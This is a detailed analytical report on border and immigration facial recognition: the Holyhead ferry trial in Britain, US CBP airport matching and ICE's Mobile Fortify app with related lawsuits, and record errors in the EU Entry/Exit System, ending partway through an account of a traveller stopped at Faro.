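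The November deployments involved about 31 million comparisons between a passenger and a photograph. If the risk per comparison stayed the same, February's longer list would raise the upper limit to about 0.06%.

Better evidence comes from railway stations in London, where police scanned more than 500,000 faces and got one false match, as reported by Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*. That puts the upper limit near 1 in 100,000, at least for the settings and the list that those police used. A false alert rate this low would be impressive. (The police spent £320,000 and made no arrests directly from the technology.)

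A trial without errors cannot show whether errors fall equally on different groups. If 300 of the November passengers were Black, zero false alerts among them would be compatible with a rate as high as 1%, which is 25 times the limit for passengers as a whole. If one of two equally sized groups had twice the false alert rate of the other, a statistician would need about 70 false alerts across both groups to have a good chance of detecting the difference. At the London rate, that means scanning 35 million people. The Home Office planned to keep anonymous demographic data on anyone the system wrongly flagged, but to compare error rates it would also need to know how many people from each group had walked past.

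The Home Office therefore has to rely on laboratory tests for evidence about bias. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested the software for two police forces and reported in 2023. At thresholds of 0.6 and 0.62, it found no statistically significant difference between ethnic groups in false matches. At 0.58 and 0.56, it found significantly more false matches among Black subjects than among white or Asian ones. At 0.64, it found no false matches in any group, and the Home Office concludes from this that its setting will not disadvantage any race. This conclusion has the same weakness as the trial, since zero errors in every group need not mean that the underlying error rates are equal. But the tests are a good reason to keep the threshold high, and they make the choice of threshold a question of equal treatment, because an officer who lowered it to 0.58 to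 catch more offenders would probably put more innocent Black passengers under suspicion.

The trials also don't show how many wanted people the system missed, because nobody knows how many listed people were on the ferries. In the laboratory, at a threshold of 0.6, the software found 83% of listed people under 20 and 93% of those over 42. Elizabeth Farries of University College Dublin told The Detail that the results show the technology does not work reliably in real-world conditions, but it may be that no listed person travelled in those three days. The Home Office could test the system by adding volunteers' photographs to the list, sending the volunteers through the port and counting how many it caught.

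A second kind of error would appear in the Home Office's table as a correct alert. The software can match a face correctly to an entry that should not be on the list, for example because a deportation order has lapsed. Kaelynn Narita of the3million, which represents EU citizens in Britain, raises this problem in The Dispute Index's *Home Office defends immigration facial recognition; groups object* (2026). Narita points to earlier mistakes in the Home Office's digital visa records and wants the ministry to explain how it finds and corrects errors before it uses the data to target people. One of the two alerts in November led to a stop but no arrest, and the table does not include the reason.

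### The legal test for scanning everyone

Under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, a state may interfere with private life only if the interference has a clear legal basis and a legitimate aim, and is necessary and proportionate to that aim. The equality duty in section 149 of the Equality Act 2010 also requires British public bodies to give proper thought to how their policies affect people of different races, sexes and ages.

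The leading British case is *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police*. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged the force's use of facial recognition cameras in a Cardiff shopping street in December 2017 and at a protest outside an arms fair the following March. He lost in the High Court but won on three grounds in the Court of Appeal in August 2020. The court held that the rules left officers too much freedom to decide whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras, so the scanning was not "in accordance with the law". The force's data protection assessment was deficient because it had overlooked this. The force had also never taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex, and it could not rely on the officer who checked each alert, because people also make mistakes.

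Bridges lost on proportionality. The court considered the effect on him negligible and held that the number of other people affected in the same way did not give it more weight. Olga Cronin of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties makes roughly the argument the court rejected when she asks, in The Detail, how scanning more than 10,000 people with no connection to wrongdoing can be proportionate. A British judge would start from the court's ruling, but its reasoning seems too convenient for the state. If each scan counts for almost nothing and a judge may not add them up, a police force could scan a whole country without the interference ever becoming serious.

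The Home Office's *Live Facial Recognition Legal Mandate* (2026) sets out the legal case for live facial recognition at Holyhead. No statute mentions the technology, so the ministry relies on a power it considers implied in the Immigration Act 1971. Its fallback is the common law, because the High Court in *Bridges* held common law powers sufficient for the police. This fallback looks weak because constables have a general common law duty to prevent and detect crime, while immigration officers get their powers from statute. The document also cites the Court of Appeal for the view that published policies can make such scanning lawful, but it omits that South Wales Police's policies had failed that test.

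The Holyhead policies would probably fare better in court than those of South Wales Police. They limited the watchlist to two defined groups and the location to ports where intelligence pointed to offenders, which addresses most of the court's objection to excessive discretion. The equality assessment and laboratory tests also go beyond what South Wales Police had done.

The Home Office argues that facial recognition is necessary because some returning deportees have changed their names or carry false documents. Border Force, the agency that staffs British ports, already checks the ferries' passenger lists, but this will not find someone travelling under a new name. The ministry adds that passengers expect less privacy in a public place with existing cameras, and that the software takes half a second to delete the data of anyone who does not match. It concludes that no less intrusive measure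 would work. This is fairly persuasive if the alternative is checking the passport of every passenger from Ireland, though a passport check would not catch a good false passport anyway. But the low number of matches weakens the case. The software found two in 7,512 faces, close to the invented port's rate of 2 in 10,000, and the more than 2,500 scans in February added none.

Biometric Update's *UK live facial recognition trial on again at Holyhead for immigration enforcement* reports that civil liberties advocates object that the scans bring back the checks the Common Travel Area is meant to spare people, and that the equipment could later serve other purposes. The second concern was reasonable. In October 2026 the Home Office extended its policy to administrative immigration cases, which do not require suspicion of a crime, and a month later Immigration Enforcement was scanning shoppers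 in central Manchester, as Right to Remain's *How we resisted Immigration Enforcement and police using live facial recognition surveillance* (2026) describes.

That extension brings Britain closer to the facts of *Glukhin v Russia*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in July 2023. Nikolay Glukhin had travelled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester. Police found pictures of the protest on Telegram and identified him, apparently with facial recognition. Days later, they used the metro's cameras to find and arrest him. A Russian court fined him for not announcing his one-man demonstration. The European Court held that Russia had violated his rights to private life and free expression. It called the technology highly intrusive, required detailed rules and strong safeguards, and said that live use needs the highest level of justification. It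 also gave weight to Glukhin's offence being minor and having endangered nobody.

Holyhead differed in important ways, since its watchlist concerned serious offences and had nothing to do with protest. But someone who has overstayed a visa is more like Glukhin than a smuggler. The Home Office will find it harder to meet the highest level of justification for using facial recognition to find such people, and British judges must take the Strasbourg ruling in Glukhin's case into account.

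The government now accepts that the law needs improving. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published on 4 November, describes the existing rules as a "vast patchwork system". It promises a specific law, compulsory independent tests for bias, and a watchdog that could seek a court injunction against a police force. The announcement refers to police, but the Home Office's accompanying *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) extends the framework to "other public bodies", which ought to include Immigration Enforcement. Liberty, the campaign group behind Bridges's case, complains in *Facial Recognition* that the proposals give little detail.

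### What a wrongly stopped ferry passenger can do

Nobody reported a false alert at Holyhead, but an officer could accept a mistaken match, stop a woman on her way to the train, check her identity and release her after forty minutes. The Home Office, which chose the people on the list, would answer for any wrong entry. The police forces supplied the equipment and some of the staff, and the immigration officer would have decided to stop her. She would have no direct claim on Irish officials, who knew of the plan beforehand and called immigration measures "entirely a matter for the UK authorities", according to The Detail's *Irish officials warned before mass facial recognition scans on Dublin–Holyhead route*.

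A woman wrongly stopped after a facial recognition alert would first have to preserve the evidence. The Home Office deletes all personal data from an alert within 24 hours, and ordinary video within 31 days unless officials need it for a complaint or an investigation. This protects her privacy, but the match score and the two images may be gone before she finds a solicitor. She should therefore complain the same day and ask the Home Office in writing to keep everything. A better rule would let the person wrongly stopped choose whether the record is deleted or kept.

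It is not obvious where a passenger should send a complaint about facial recognition. Gikay (2026), a legal academic at Brunel University who responded to the government's consultation, proposes a single place for complaints and redress under an independent regulator. This would help her more than the watchdog's power to seek an injunction, which protects future passengers. The two leading cases suggest that she would win only modest remedies in court. Bridges obtained a declaration that the scanning had been unlawful, and the European Court of Human Rights awarded Glukhin €9,800 plus costs against Russia, which had already left the Convention system.

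### How American ports build a gallery

CBP checks faces with the Traveler Verification Service. Before a flight, the airline sends CBP the passenger list. CBP collects photographs of those passengers from passport and visa applications and earlier border crossings, and puts them in a temporary gallery for that flight. A camera at the inspection desk or departure gate photographs each traveller, and the software compares the picture with the gallery. This one-to-many comparison may involve 300 people instead of the thousands on a watchlist, so the risk of matching a stranger is much smaller. CBP has no passenger list for people who arrive at land crossings on foot, but it can compare each face with the photograph in the traveller's document.

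When the match succeeds, the officer sees the traveller's record and asks the usual questions. A match confirms identity but does not entitle the traveller to enter. When a match fails on departure, airline staff or a CBP officer can take another photograph or compare the passenger with the passport. On arrival, the officer does the same and may also take fingerprints. If doubts remain, the traveller goes to secondary inspection.

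The legal basis is firmer than at Holyhead, at least for foreigners. Congress has long required a biometric record of their arrivals and departures. The Department of Homeland Security's final rule, in force since 26 December 2025, lets CBP photograph all noncitizens on entry and exit at airports, seaports and land crossings. It ended the limits on exit trials and the exemptions for diplomats, most Canadian visitors, children under 14 and people over 79. A noncitizen who refuses on arrival may be found inadmissible. US citizens can decline and ask for a manual passport check. CBP says it deletes citizens' photographs within 12 hours, but it can keep foreigners' photographs for up to 75 years.

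CBP is also moving towards letting travellers arrive without showing a document. Under its Enhanced Passenger Processing, a camera photographs returning US citizens as they approach, and software finds their record before they reach the officer, who may not open their passport. Travellers still need to carry a passport, and it may become more important because it is their best evidence when the camera fails to recognise them.

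### Who fails to match

A 2018 report by the department's inspector general found that, in the departure trials, the software matched passengers 98% of the time when CBP had a usable photograph. But CBP confirmed only 85% of all passengers, because networks failed, staff were short and delayed flights left too little time for boarding. CBP also could not consistently match people of certain ages and nationalities, because photographs in the gallery were missing or poor. NEC, whose algorithm CBP uses, can hardly be held responsible for photographs that the government never had.

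The Government Accountability Office, the audit office of Congress, reported similar results in 2020. The departure system met CBP's accuracy requirements, but the cameras captured only about 80% of the intended passengers, against a target of 97%. CBP monitored performance by sampling a couple of flights per airport each week, so problems with a badly placed camera could go undetected for some time. It had also audited only one of its more than 20 airline partners for compliance with its privacy rules. Airlines often operate the gate cameras, but CBP is accountable to travellers because it set the requirements and did little to check that they were met.

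These figures are old, and algorithms have improved. In 2021, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) simulated boarding for flights of 420 passengers each. The seven best algorithms recognised at least 99.5% of passengers from a single stored photograph. At 99.5%, the system would still fail to recognise about two people per flight. Bad light and hurried passengers would increase that number in a live airport.

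NIST's main study of demographic differences is Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka's *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3* (2019), which covered 189 algorithms and more than 18 million photographs. It separates the two kinds of error, and they behave very differently:

| | False match (two people taken for one) | Failed match (one person taken for two) |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Rates often differ by a factor of 10 to 100 or more between countries of birth. They are highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and lowest for Eastern Europeans. | Differences are smaller, often below a factor of 3. In border photographs, people born in Africa and the Caribbean fail more often. |
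| Sex | Women have higher rates, commonly two to five times those of men. | Women often fail more, but this varies by algorithm. |
| Age | Older people and children have higher rates. | In border photographs, the disadvantage of people born in Africa and the Caribbean grows with age. |

NIST has since kept testing new algorithms. The best have become much more accurate, but differences in false matches by age, sex and origin persist and vary greatly between products. Several Chinese algorithms did not have higher error rates for East Asian faces, probably because their developers had trained them on more such faces. An NEC algorithm showed no detectable difference in false matches when searching a large database. This is reassuring for Holyhead and the American ports, but each agency runs its own version with its own settings and photographs, so NIST's result may not hold there.

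The department's new rule makes age-related errors a more pressing problem because it ends the exemptions for the youngest and oldest travellers, for whom facial recognition software tends to work worst. A child's face may have changed a great deal since the passport photograph was taken, and the parents' only remedy is to pay for a new passport.

### A false match and a failed match

A false alert at Holyhead gives an officer reason to think that an innocent passenger has defied a deportation order, and the officer may arrest her on reasonable suspicion. She then has to show that she is not the person on the list. She may have little proof of her identity, because people can travel on this route without a passport.

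A failed match at an American airport carries no such accusation, because it means only that the software did not connect the traveller's face with a photograph. The traveller can usually settle the matter with a passport or fingerprints, and may lose only a minute. But failures are far more common. By 2025 CBP had processed more than 500 million travellers with facial comparison and credited it with catching just over 2,000 impostors. Even if only 1% of genuine travellers failed to match, there would be 5 million failures, or about 2,500 for each impostor caught. An officer who treated a failed match as a sign of fraud would therefore nearly always be wrong. The consequences also depend on nationality, because CBP cannot refuse entry to someone who has established US citizenship, whereas a foreigner who cannot satisfy the officer may have to fly home.

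False matches can also happen in an American gallery, but they tend to help impostors. An impostor who resembles a passport's owner may get through, and the owner may later find somebody else's journey recorded under their name.

The right threshold differs between the two systems. The Home Office was right to set it high at Holyhead, because missing an offender leaves the port no worse off than it was without the cameras, while a false alert can lead to an arrest. CBP has less scope to raise its threshold, because each increase sends more honest travellers to an officer. A better remedy for CBP is a quick manual check whose result overrides the software. CBP should also measure how long travellers wait for that check, by age, sex and nationality, because a published match rate of 98% does not show what happened to the other 2%.

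## Mobile Fortify: face scans by immigration agents in the United States

Mobile Fortify is a phone app that agents use on people they stop in streets and car parks. In 2025 the Department of Homeland Security connected it to the same matching service that airport cameras use. An airport camera compares a traveller with the few hundred people booked on a flight, but there is no passenger list for a street stop. CBP built the app and supports Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) as its technical provider, according to Biometric Update's *ICE’s use of CBP biometric surveillance app built on paper thin oversight*. In the EU's terms, CBP is therefore the provider and ICE is a deployer. CBP is also a deployer because its own agents carry the app.

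Agents use Mobile Fortify hundreds of miles inland, but it is still a border system because its users include border agents and it identifies people from records the government collected when they crossed a border or applied for a visa. An agent on a Chicago street can use it to identify a visitor whom CBP photographed on arrival years earlier.

### How a scan works

The agent photographs a face, and the app sends the picture to CBP's Traveler Verification Service. If the service finds no match, the agent can try fingerprints, according to the department's privacy analysis, as described in the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*. The phone's camera can read fingerprints, so the agent needs no separate scanner, according to Straight Arrow News' *Facial recognition app gives ICE access to 200 million images*. Illinois and Chicago,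 which sued over the app, say it also searches Border Patrol's enforcement databases and the department's main biometric system, which holds immigration histories and earlier encounters with its officers. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit casts new light on ICE, CBP’s expanding biometric, visual surveillance dragnet* describes their complaint at length.

When the search finds someone, the agent sees their name, date of birth, nationality, the "alien number" on their immigration file, and whether an immigration judge has ordered their deportation. This list comes from 404 Media's *Inside ICE’s Supercharged Facial Recognition App of 200 Million Images*, which drew on ICE material that included the app's user manuals. The screen thus shows both who the person is and whether the government may deport them, but the software estimates only their identity. The rest comes from a file, which can be out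 of date, like an entry on a watchlist.

The manuals mention 200 million images. Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) reports that the databases behind the app hold more than 1.2 billion. As with a watchlist, more images mean more chances of a false match. The table again assumes a rate of one false match per million comparisons between strangers.

| Gallery | Images | Wrong matches per search | Error rate needed for one wrong match in 100 searches |
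|---|---|---|---|
| One flight | 300 | 0.0003 | 1 in 30,000 |
| The app, according to its manuals | 200 million | 200 | 1 in 20 billion |
| The app, according to Bloomberg News | 1.2 billion | 1,200 | 1 in 120 billion |

The error rate is hypothetical, and the app may not search every image each time. A strict match threshold and a good photograph would greatly reduce the numbers. But a phone picture of a frightened person at dawn is seldom good, and Wired's *ICE and CBP's Face-Recognition App Can't Actually Verify Who People Are* concludes from government records that the app was not designed to identify people reliably in the street. Some of the people agents scan will also have no photograph in the databases, so any name the app returns for them will be wrong.

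### The two scans in Oregon

The best evidence of how agents use the app comes from *M-J-M-A- v. Wamsley*, a federal lawsuit over ICE's warrantless arrests in Oregon. Officers testified under oath, and Judge Mustafa Kasubhai drew on their testimony in an opinion of 27 February 2026. Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight* summarises the opinion.

The October 2025 operation began with a different app, Elite, which shows agents a map of people with an "immigration nexus". That term could mean only a past dealing with the immigration authorities, and could include naturalised citizens. According to testimony, the app's leads were generally "not accurate". In Woodburn, officers watched a man get into a white van and ran the number plate. The registered owner was on a target list, so they followed the van without confirming who was driving. IBTimes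 UK reports that they smashed a window and pulled out a woman on her way to work, whom court papers call M-J-M-A-. Agents detained about 35 other people that day.

An officer then photographed her face. The first search produced a "similar person", and the officer "wasn't sure if it was her or not". A second search returned a different person. The officer called one of the results "a maybe". Kasubhai noted that the woman was only a possible match to people already in the system, and that the officers could not have been certain without fingerprints.

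404 Media's *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice*, which draws on testimony from a CBP official, reports that the app gave two different names for the same woman and that both were wrong. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1353* (2026) still relies on 404 Media alone, but the judge's opinion now confirms that the two searches pointed to different people, which means at least one scan failed.

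The officers scanned M-J-M-A- after they had pulled her from the van, so a match could at most have justified keeping her, not seizing her in the first place. An officer who got "a maybe" had good reason to look for other evidence, but pressure to make arrests discouraged it. One ICE agent testified that his team had verbal orders to aim for eight arrests a day. People under that pressure are likely to treat "similar person" as a match.

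Kasubhai granted a preliminary injunction, finding that the plaintiffs would probably succeed in showing that ICE had arrested people in Oregon without properly assessing whether they were likely to escape before officers could get a warrant. The government's lawyers replied that Todd Lyons, then ICE's acting director, had dealt with the problem in a January memo by telling agents to make and record that assessment at every warrantless arrest. The judge suggested that the memo did not match what agents had been doing. His injunction covers how officers decide to make arrests and does not stop them from using the app.

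### Why ICE calls a match definitive

ICE has told lawmakers that a Mobile Fortify result is a "definitive" determination of immigration status and should be trusted over a birth certificate, according to 404 Media, which is very different from what the officer said in Oregon. The most detailed public version comes second-hand from Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, who said ICE had indicated that an officer "may ignore evidence of American citizenship" if the app identifies the person as an alien. Laperruque (2025), in *ICE's Reckless Reliance on Facial Recognition Puts Us All In Danger*, quotes Thompson's account and argues that ICE has abandoned a principle on which police and privacy advocates agree.

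ICE has good reason to consider a face match alongside a birth certificate, but not to ignore the certificate. A birth certificate has no photograph, so it can prove that a certain person was born in Ohio without proving that the holder is that person. A face match is evidence on that point. But if a man gives a name and produces a birth certificate and bank cards in that name, an officer should want much more than one phone search before concluding that he is somebody else. The certificate also matters because ICE has no power to deport a citizen, so proof of citizenship is evidence about whether ICE has any authority over the person.

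Police forces have mostly taken the opposite approach. Laperruque cites a New York police commissioner who called a match "merely a lead", a Miami rule that a match is not probable cause, and similar rules in Philadelphia, Los Angeles and Detroit. More than half a dozen states have put the principle into law. Laperruque also connects the app to a 2025 opinion defending immigration stops, in which Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that people who are lawfully in the country will be free to go after a brief encounter. If agents believe the app over people's papers, that assurance no longer holds for anyone the software mistakes for someone who can be deported.

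### Jesús Gutiérrez in Chicago

In September 2025 Homeland Security sent agents to Chicago for a large deportation campaign, Operation Midway Blitz. Illinois and Chicago allege that agents there detained a resident named Jesús Gutiérrez after he told them he was a US citizen but had no identification on him. They allegedly handcuffed him, put him in an unmarked vehicle and scanned his face with Mobile Fortify. The agents then confirmed his citizenship and let him go.

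No judge evaluated this account before the suit ended. The Oregon testimony establishes that officers use the app during arrests. NPR's *ICE has spun a massive surveillance web* (2026) collected dozens of accounts of encounters with federal immigration officers, and immigration lawyers told NPR's reporters that agents had used facial recognition on their clients. This evidence makes the allegation about Gutiérrez believable but does not prove it.

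If the allegation is true, the software worked correctly and helped end a mistaken detention. Agents had handcuffed a man because he could not prove his citizenship on the spot, although US law does not require citizens to carry proof. A more accurate algorithm would not have prevented the handcuffing. The app may even have made the stop more likely, since an agent who can check anyone within moments has less need to decide beforehand whether there is a reason to suspect them. Illinois and Chicago describe a similar scene near a school in Aurora, where one agent asked another, "Can you do facial?" after a teenager said he was a citizen but had no identification.

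Gutiérrez was also lucky that the search worked. If it had failed, agents who expected the app to establish his nationality might have kept holding him, even though a failed search is no evidence of nationality either way.

### The 2023 directive and the privacy review

Homeland Security once had detailed rules on facial recognition. Directive 026-11, of September 2023, covered every use of the technology in the department. It required tests for bias and gave the privacy and civil rights offices a role in oversight. It also forbade officers to target people solely for exercising their constitutional rights, or to use the technology for "systemic, indiscriminate, or wide-scale monitoring". US citizens could opt out of uses that had nothing to do with law enforcement. The right to opt out would not have helped Gutiérrez, since the agents would have called his scan law enforcement. But the ban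 on indiscriminate monitoring would at least have given the department's lawyers a basis for asking questions.

The directive disappeared from the department's website in February 2025. EPIC's *Complaint* (2026), filed by the Electronic Privacy Information Center and three US citizens who had watched immigration agents at work, uses archived web pages to date its withdrawal to between 14 and 19 February. Illinois and Chicago also allege a withdrawal that month. The page's removal is weaker evidence of repeal than a signed order would be, and in November 2025 Laperruque still thought it possible that the old rules were in force and ICE was breaking them. The difference matters little to someone whom agents have scanned, because nobody can hold an officer to a rule that the department will not disclose.

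The department also archived a 2016 policy that allowed its mobile apps to collect personal information only if it was directly needed for a mission and the collection was justified in writing. ICE began using Mobile Fortify on 20 May 2025, according to the AI Incident Database, about three months after the department had dropped both policies. Wired reports that the department approved the app only after abandoning its privacy rules.

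The department did complete a privacy threshold analysis, a short form that its privacy staff use to decide whether a system needs a fuller assessment. EPIC (2025) reports that, according to this analysis, nobody can opt out of a scan and the government will keep the data for 15 years, including data on citizens and permanent residents. Illinois and Chicago make the same claim about retention in their suit. That claim is better supported than most of their allegations because it matches the department's own paperwork, but no one has tested how long officials actually keep each photograph.

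CBP's 12-hour limit on keeping citizens' airport photographs does not apply to Mobile Fortify. If an agent photographs a citizen outside the terminal, the picture may stay in government databases into the 2040s. According to Biometric Update, the privacy filing was strong enough to let ICE move fast but would not survive sustained scrutiny by Congress or the courts.

Long retention also leaves more time for the records to be used in ways that harm the people scanned. EPIC and its fellow plaintiffs say that agents in Minneapolis scanned people observing arrests and told them their faces would go into a database. They also say that CBP has cancelled observers' trusted-traveller status.

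### The suit by Illinois and Chicago

Illinois and Chicago sued Homeland Security, ICE and CBP on 12 January 2026. The Illinois Attorney General's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) challenges seven policies, including face and fingerprint scanning, roving patrols, warrantless arrests and the use of tear gas.

The state and city argued that Congress lets the department collect biometric data inside the country only after it has started proceedings to remove someone. Agents with Mobile Fortify collect the data first and use it to find out whether they have grounds for proceedings. The plaintiffs also relied on state law restricting the collection of biometric data and on the Illinois constitution, which protects privacy expressly and, as courts have read it, more broadly than the federal Fourth Amendment does. They alleged that the department's policy lets agents scan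 anyone they "encounter", and that person's associates, without suspicion. By the plaintiffs' count, agents had used the app more than 100,000 times. If only 1% of those scans had produced a wrong name, there would have been more than 1,000 errors.

The department filed a motion to dismiss the case. It also planned to ask for a halt to discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over evidence, until the judge ruled on that motion, according to Mustafa (2026), in *State of Illinois v. Department of Homeland Security*. The plaintiffs could have used discovery to seek the app's match threshold and any record of its errors.

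Judge Sara Ellis dismissed the suit on 30 November 2026. She held that Illinois and Chicago lacked standing, the right to bring the case, because many agents had left by the time they sued and only "speculation as to possible future alleged misconduct" remained. Ellis added that she "does not condone" what the administration did, according to a Chicago Sun-Times passage reproduced in Miller's *Isabel’s afternoon roundup* (2026). She gave the plaintiffs until 1 February 2027 to refile with narrower claims about policies in which they have a direct interest and that agents are enforcing at the time. According to Focal News' *Federal Judge Dismisses Illinois and Chicago Lawsuit Over Operation Midway Blitz* (2026), Ellis also noted that an appeals court had thrown out her earlier order limiting the agents' use of force, and that the return of agents that many had feared in 2026 never reached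 the scale of the first campaign.

So the legality of the scans remains open. A new complaint about Mobile Fortify could meet the judge's second condition if agents are still scanning people in Illinois when the plaintiffs file it. The first condition is harder for the state to meet, because agents photograph residents and not the state itself. An individual resident could meet the first condition more easily but may struggle with the second. In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), the Supreme Court refused to let a man whom police had choked seek an order against chokeholds, because he could not show that they were likely to choke him again. Someone whom agents have scanned once could face the same objection.

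The 15-year retention of photographs may offer a way around this obstacle, because an agency that keeps a photograph continues to affect the person in it. EPIC's suit, filed in California in July 2026, uses the Privacy Act, which generally bars federal agencies from keeping records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights. The government will probably rely on the Act's exception for authorised law enforcement activity.

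### Whether a match can justify an arrest

A federal court in Kentucky has come closest to answering this, in a case unrelated to immigration. In 2024 police arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud after Ryan Kilmer, a detective in the town of Florence, identified him with facial recognition. Prosecutors dropped the charges the following year, when Osorio showed that he had not been at the bank. He sued Kilmer for false arrest and malicious prosecution, and on 6 November 2026 Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the case. Meredith wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports the ruling.

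Meredith also denied Kilmer *qualified immunity* for now. This doctrine protects officials from claims for damages unless they violated clearly established law. The judge saw good reason to believe that Kilmer would not have obtained a warrant if he had fully explained how he got Osorio's name. Kilmer denies wrongdoing. At this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so Osorio still has to prove that Kilmer had nothing besides the match.

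The Fourth Amendment binds federal agents as well as town detectives, and lawyers for people arrested after a Mobile Fortify scan will surely quote Meredith's sentence. But one trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts, and Osorio was arrested for a crime, while ICE mostly makes civil arrests. The *Escobar Molina PI decision* (2025), from a case about immigration arrests in Washington, D.C., sets out two powers to make civil arrests. An agent may arrest a noncitizen on an administrative warrant, which an immigration official signs, or without a warrant if there is reason to believe that the person is in the country unlawfully and is likely to escape before a warrant can be obtained. No judge is involved before either kind of arrest, so Meredith's point about what Kilmer should have told the court that issued the warrant has no direct equivalent.

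In Kentucky, the match was the only thing connecting Osorio with the bank. A Mobile Fortify match, by contrast, leads to a file. If that file contains a deportation order, a government lawyer can say that the arrest was based on an immigration judge's decision and that the software only found it. That argument is good when the match is right, but the order applies only to the person in the file. If there is a 60% chance that the woman in front of the agent is that person, there is at most a 60% chance that the order is hers, however sound the order is.

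Under the wording of the statute, even a perfect match should not be enough for a warrantless immigration arrest, however other courts treat the Kentucky ruling. A match may show who someone is and that they have no right to stay, but it does not show that they are likely to flee, which the statute also requires. Kasubhai found that ICE officers in Oregon had probably been skipping that part of the test. A person's file might contain evidence that they are likely to flee, such as a string of missed hearings, but an officer would have to read it and make the judgement.

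Federal agents are also harder to sue for damages than Kilmer, so fewer such cases will reach a judge. The distinction between federal and local officers is also becoming less clear. Anderson (2026), in *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app*, reports on a Homeland Security document that outlines plans to give local police the technology. According to Biometric Update's *ICE plans to give local police facial recognition app for immigration enforcement*, the document describes an app that CBP developed for "non-federal law enforcement officers" working with ICE, with a launch date of 24 September 2025. Federal immigration law treats local officers as federal when they are sued over immigration enforcement they carried out under a formal agreement with ICE. If Kilmer had arrested Osorio on an immigration charge under such an agreement, Osorio might have had no case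 against him.

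## The EU Entry/Exit System and false records of overstaying

People whom American agents scan with Mobile Fortify have no obvious place to dispute the result. By contrast, EU law gives travellers in the Entry/Exit System (EES) the right to have a false record corrected, to appeal against a refusal of entry, and to claim compensation from the state at fault. But they usually have to exercise these rights from abroad, and often in a different country from the one that stopped them.

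The typical error is the one that caught the novelist Jojo Moyes, an exit that nobody recorded.

### How the system counts days

The EES covers people from outside the EU who come for a short stay, with or without a visa. It does not cover holders of residence permits or long-stay visas. *Regulation (EU) 2017/2226* (2017), the EES Regulation, requires border officers to create a file for each new traveller with their name, date of birth, nationality, passport details and facial image. Travellers who need no visa, such as Britons and Americans, also give four fingerprints unless they are under 12. Each entry adds a record to the file with the date, time and crossing point, and the exit should complete that record.

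The limit itself comes from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2016/399* (2016), known as the Schengen Borders Code. On any day *t* of a stay, the count is

*D*(*t*) = days spent in the area from *t* − 179 to *t*

and the stay is lawful while *D*(*t*) is at most 90. The days of entry and exit both count.

Suppose a traveller enters on 1 May and leaves on 20 May, but nobody records the exit. The traveller comes back on 1 September.

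| Date | Days counted by the EES | Days really spent in the area |
|---|---|---|
| 20 May, traveller leaves | 20 | 20 |
| 29 July, at home | 90 | 20 |
| 30 July, at home | 91, flagged as an overstay | 20 |
| 1 September, traveller returns | 124 | 21 |

The officer sees a 34-day overstay. In fact the traveller has used 21 days, including the day of return, and has 69 left.

Waiting does not help, because the missing exit leaves the stay open. The false count would rise to 180 by late October and remain there, whereas with the exit recorded, the May trip would have dropped out of the 180-day window entirely by 16 November. The EES normally erases an entry/exit record three years after the exit, but if no exit is recorded, it keeps the record for five years after the permitted stay ran out. The trade site Travelling for Business advises people to keep their boarding passes for 180 days, which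 is too short for someone who returns after a year and finds the old stay still open.

The officer at the desk can tell that such a record is missing an exit, because someone who arrives from London on 1 September must have left at some point since May. The only doubt is whether the person left on 20 May or 31 August. The software lists people as overstayers if they have no recorded exit or if their recorded exit came too late, and national authorities can consult this list. Officers should be much more cautious about a missing exit than about a late one, since the border service may have failed to record it.

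Travellers can check for the error before they leave home. The EES Regulation requires a website where they can enter their passport details and travel dates to see how many days they can still stay. The website uses EES data, so if an exit is missing, the number of days keeps falling after the traveller has left. Some people have seen it reach zero while they were at home. The Commission's older short-stay calculator uses only the dates the traveller types in, so it cannot reveal a missing record.

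### How an exit goes missing

When departure queues grow too long, officers sometimes suspend the electronic checks and inspect passports by hand. Travelling for Business reported in August 2026 that travellers had passed through these manual checks without a stamp or an exit record.

Under Article 9 of the Borders Code, the officer in command may relax checks when unforeseeable traffic makes the wait excessive, and should generally relax exit checks before entry checks. Officers must still enter each crossing in the EES, by hand if necessary. If the central system fails, they must store the data locally and upload it later.

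A temporary mechanism also let states partly suspend the system during the summer. Biometric Update reports that it was due to end on 6 September and that nine countries, including France, Germany and Portugal, asked to keep it. According to Pasola, airports could register crossings in an older system instead. If an exit is recorded only in the older system, the EES keeps counting the traveller's days of stay. In a compensation claim, it could matter how far the mechanism excused officers from recording exits in the EES.

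Other EES records have been wrong too. One traveller told Which? that they were held for two hours at the border between Serbia and Romania because the EES had no record of their entry at Folkestone, where French officers check passengers before they board the Channel Tunnel train. An officer at Amsterdam told another traveller that the e-gates had rejected his passport because he had several EES files and the gates could not determine which to use. In Gibraltar, a territory of roughly 40,000 people, the government had received 895 emails about registration problems by 18 November 2026, compared with around 500 one month before. It is working with the Commission on a plan to remove wrong entries, according to GBC's *895 reports of incorrect EES registrations received by Government*.

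### The traveller stopped at Faro

Michelle O'Gorman, a British woman who often visits Portugal, was leaving through Faro airport on 28 March 2026 when officers told her she had overstayed and could not return to any Schengen country for 180 days. She had spent 61 days in the area, and her passport stamps showed it, but by her account the officers would not listen. They gave her no written notice and did not mark her passport. O'Gorman wrote to Gill Charlton, a travel expert at the Telegraph, and together they sent scans of the passport to the Portuguese authorities. Within hours, officials in Lisbon confirmed the 61 days, so she was free to return, The Spanish Eye reports.

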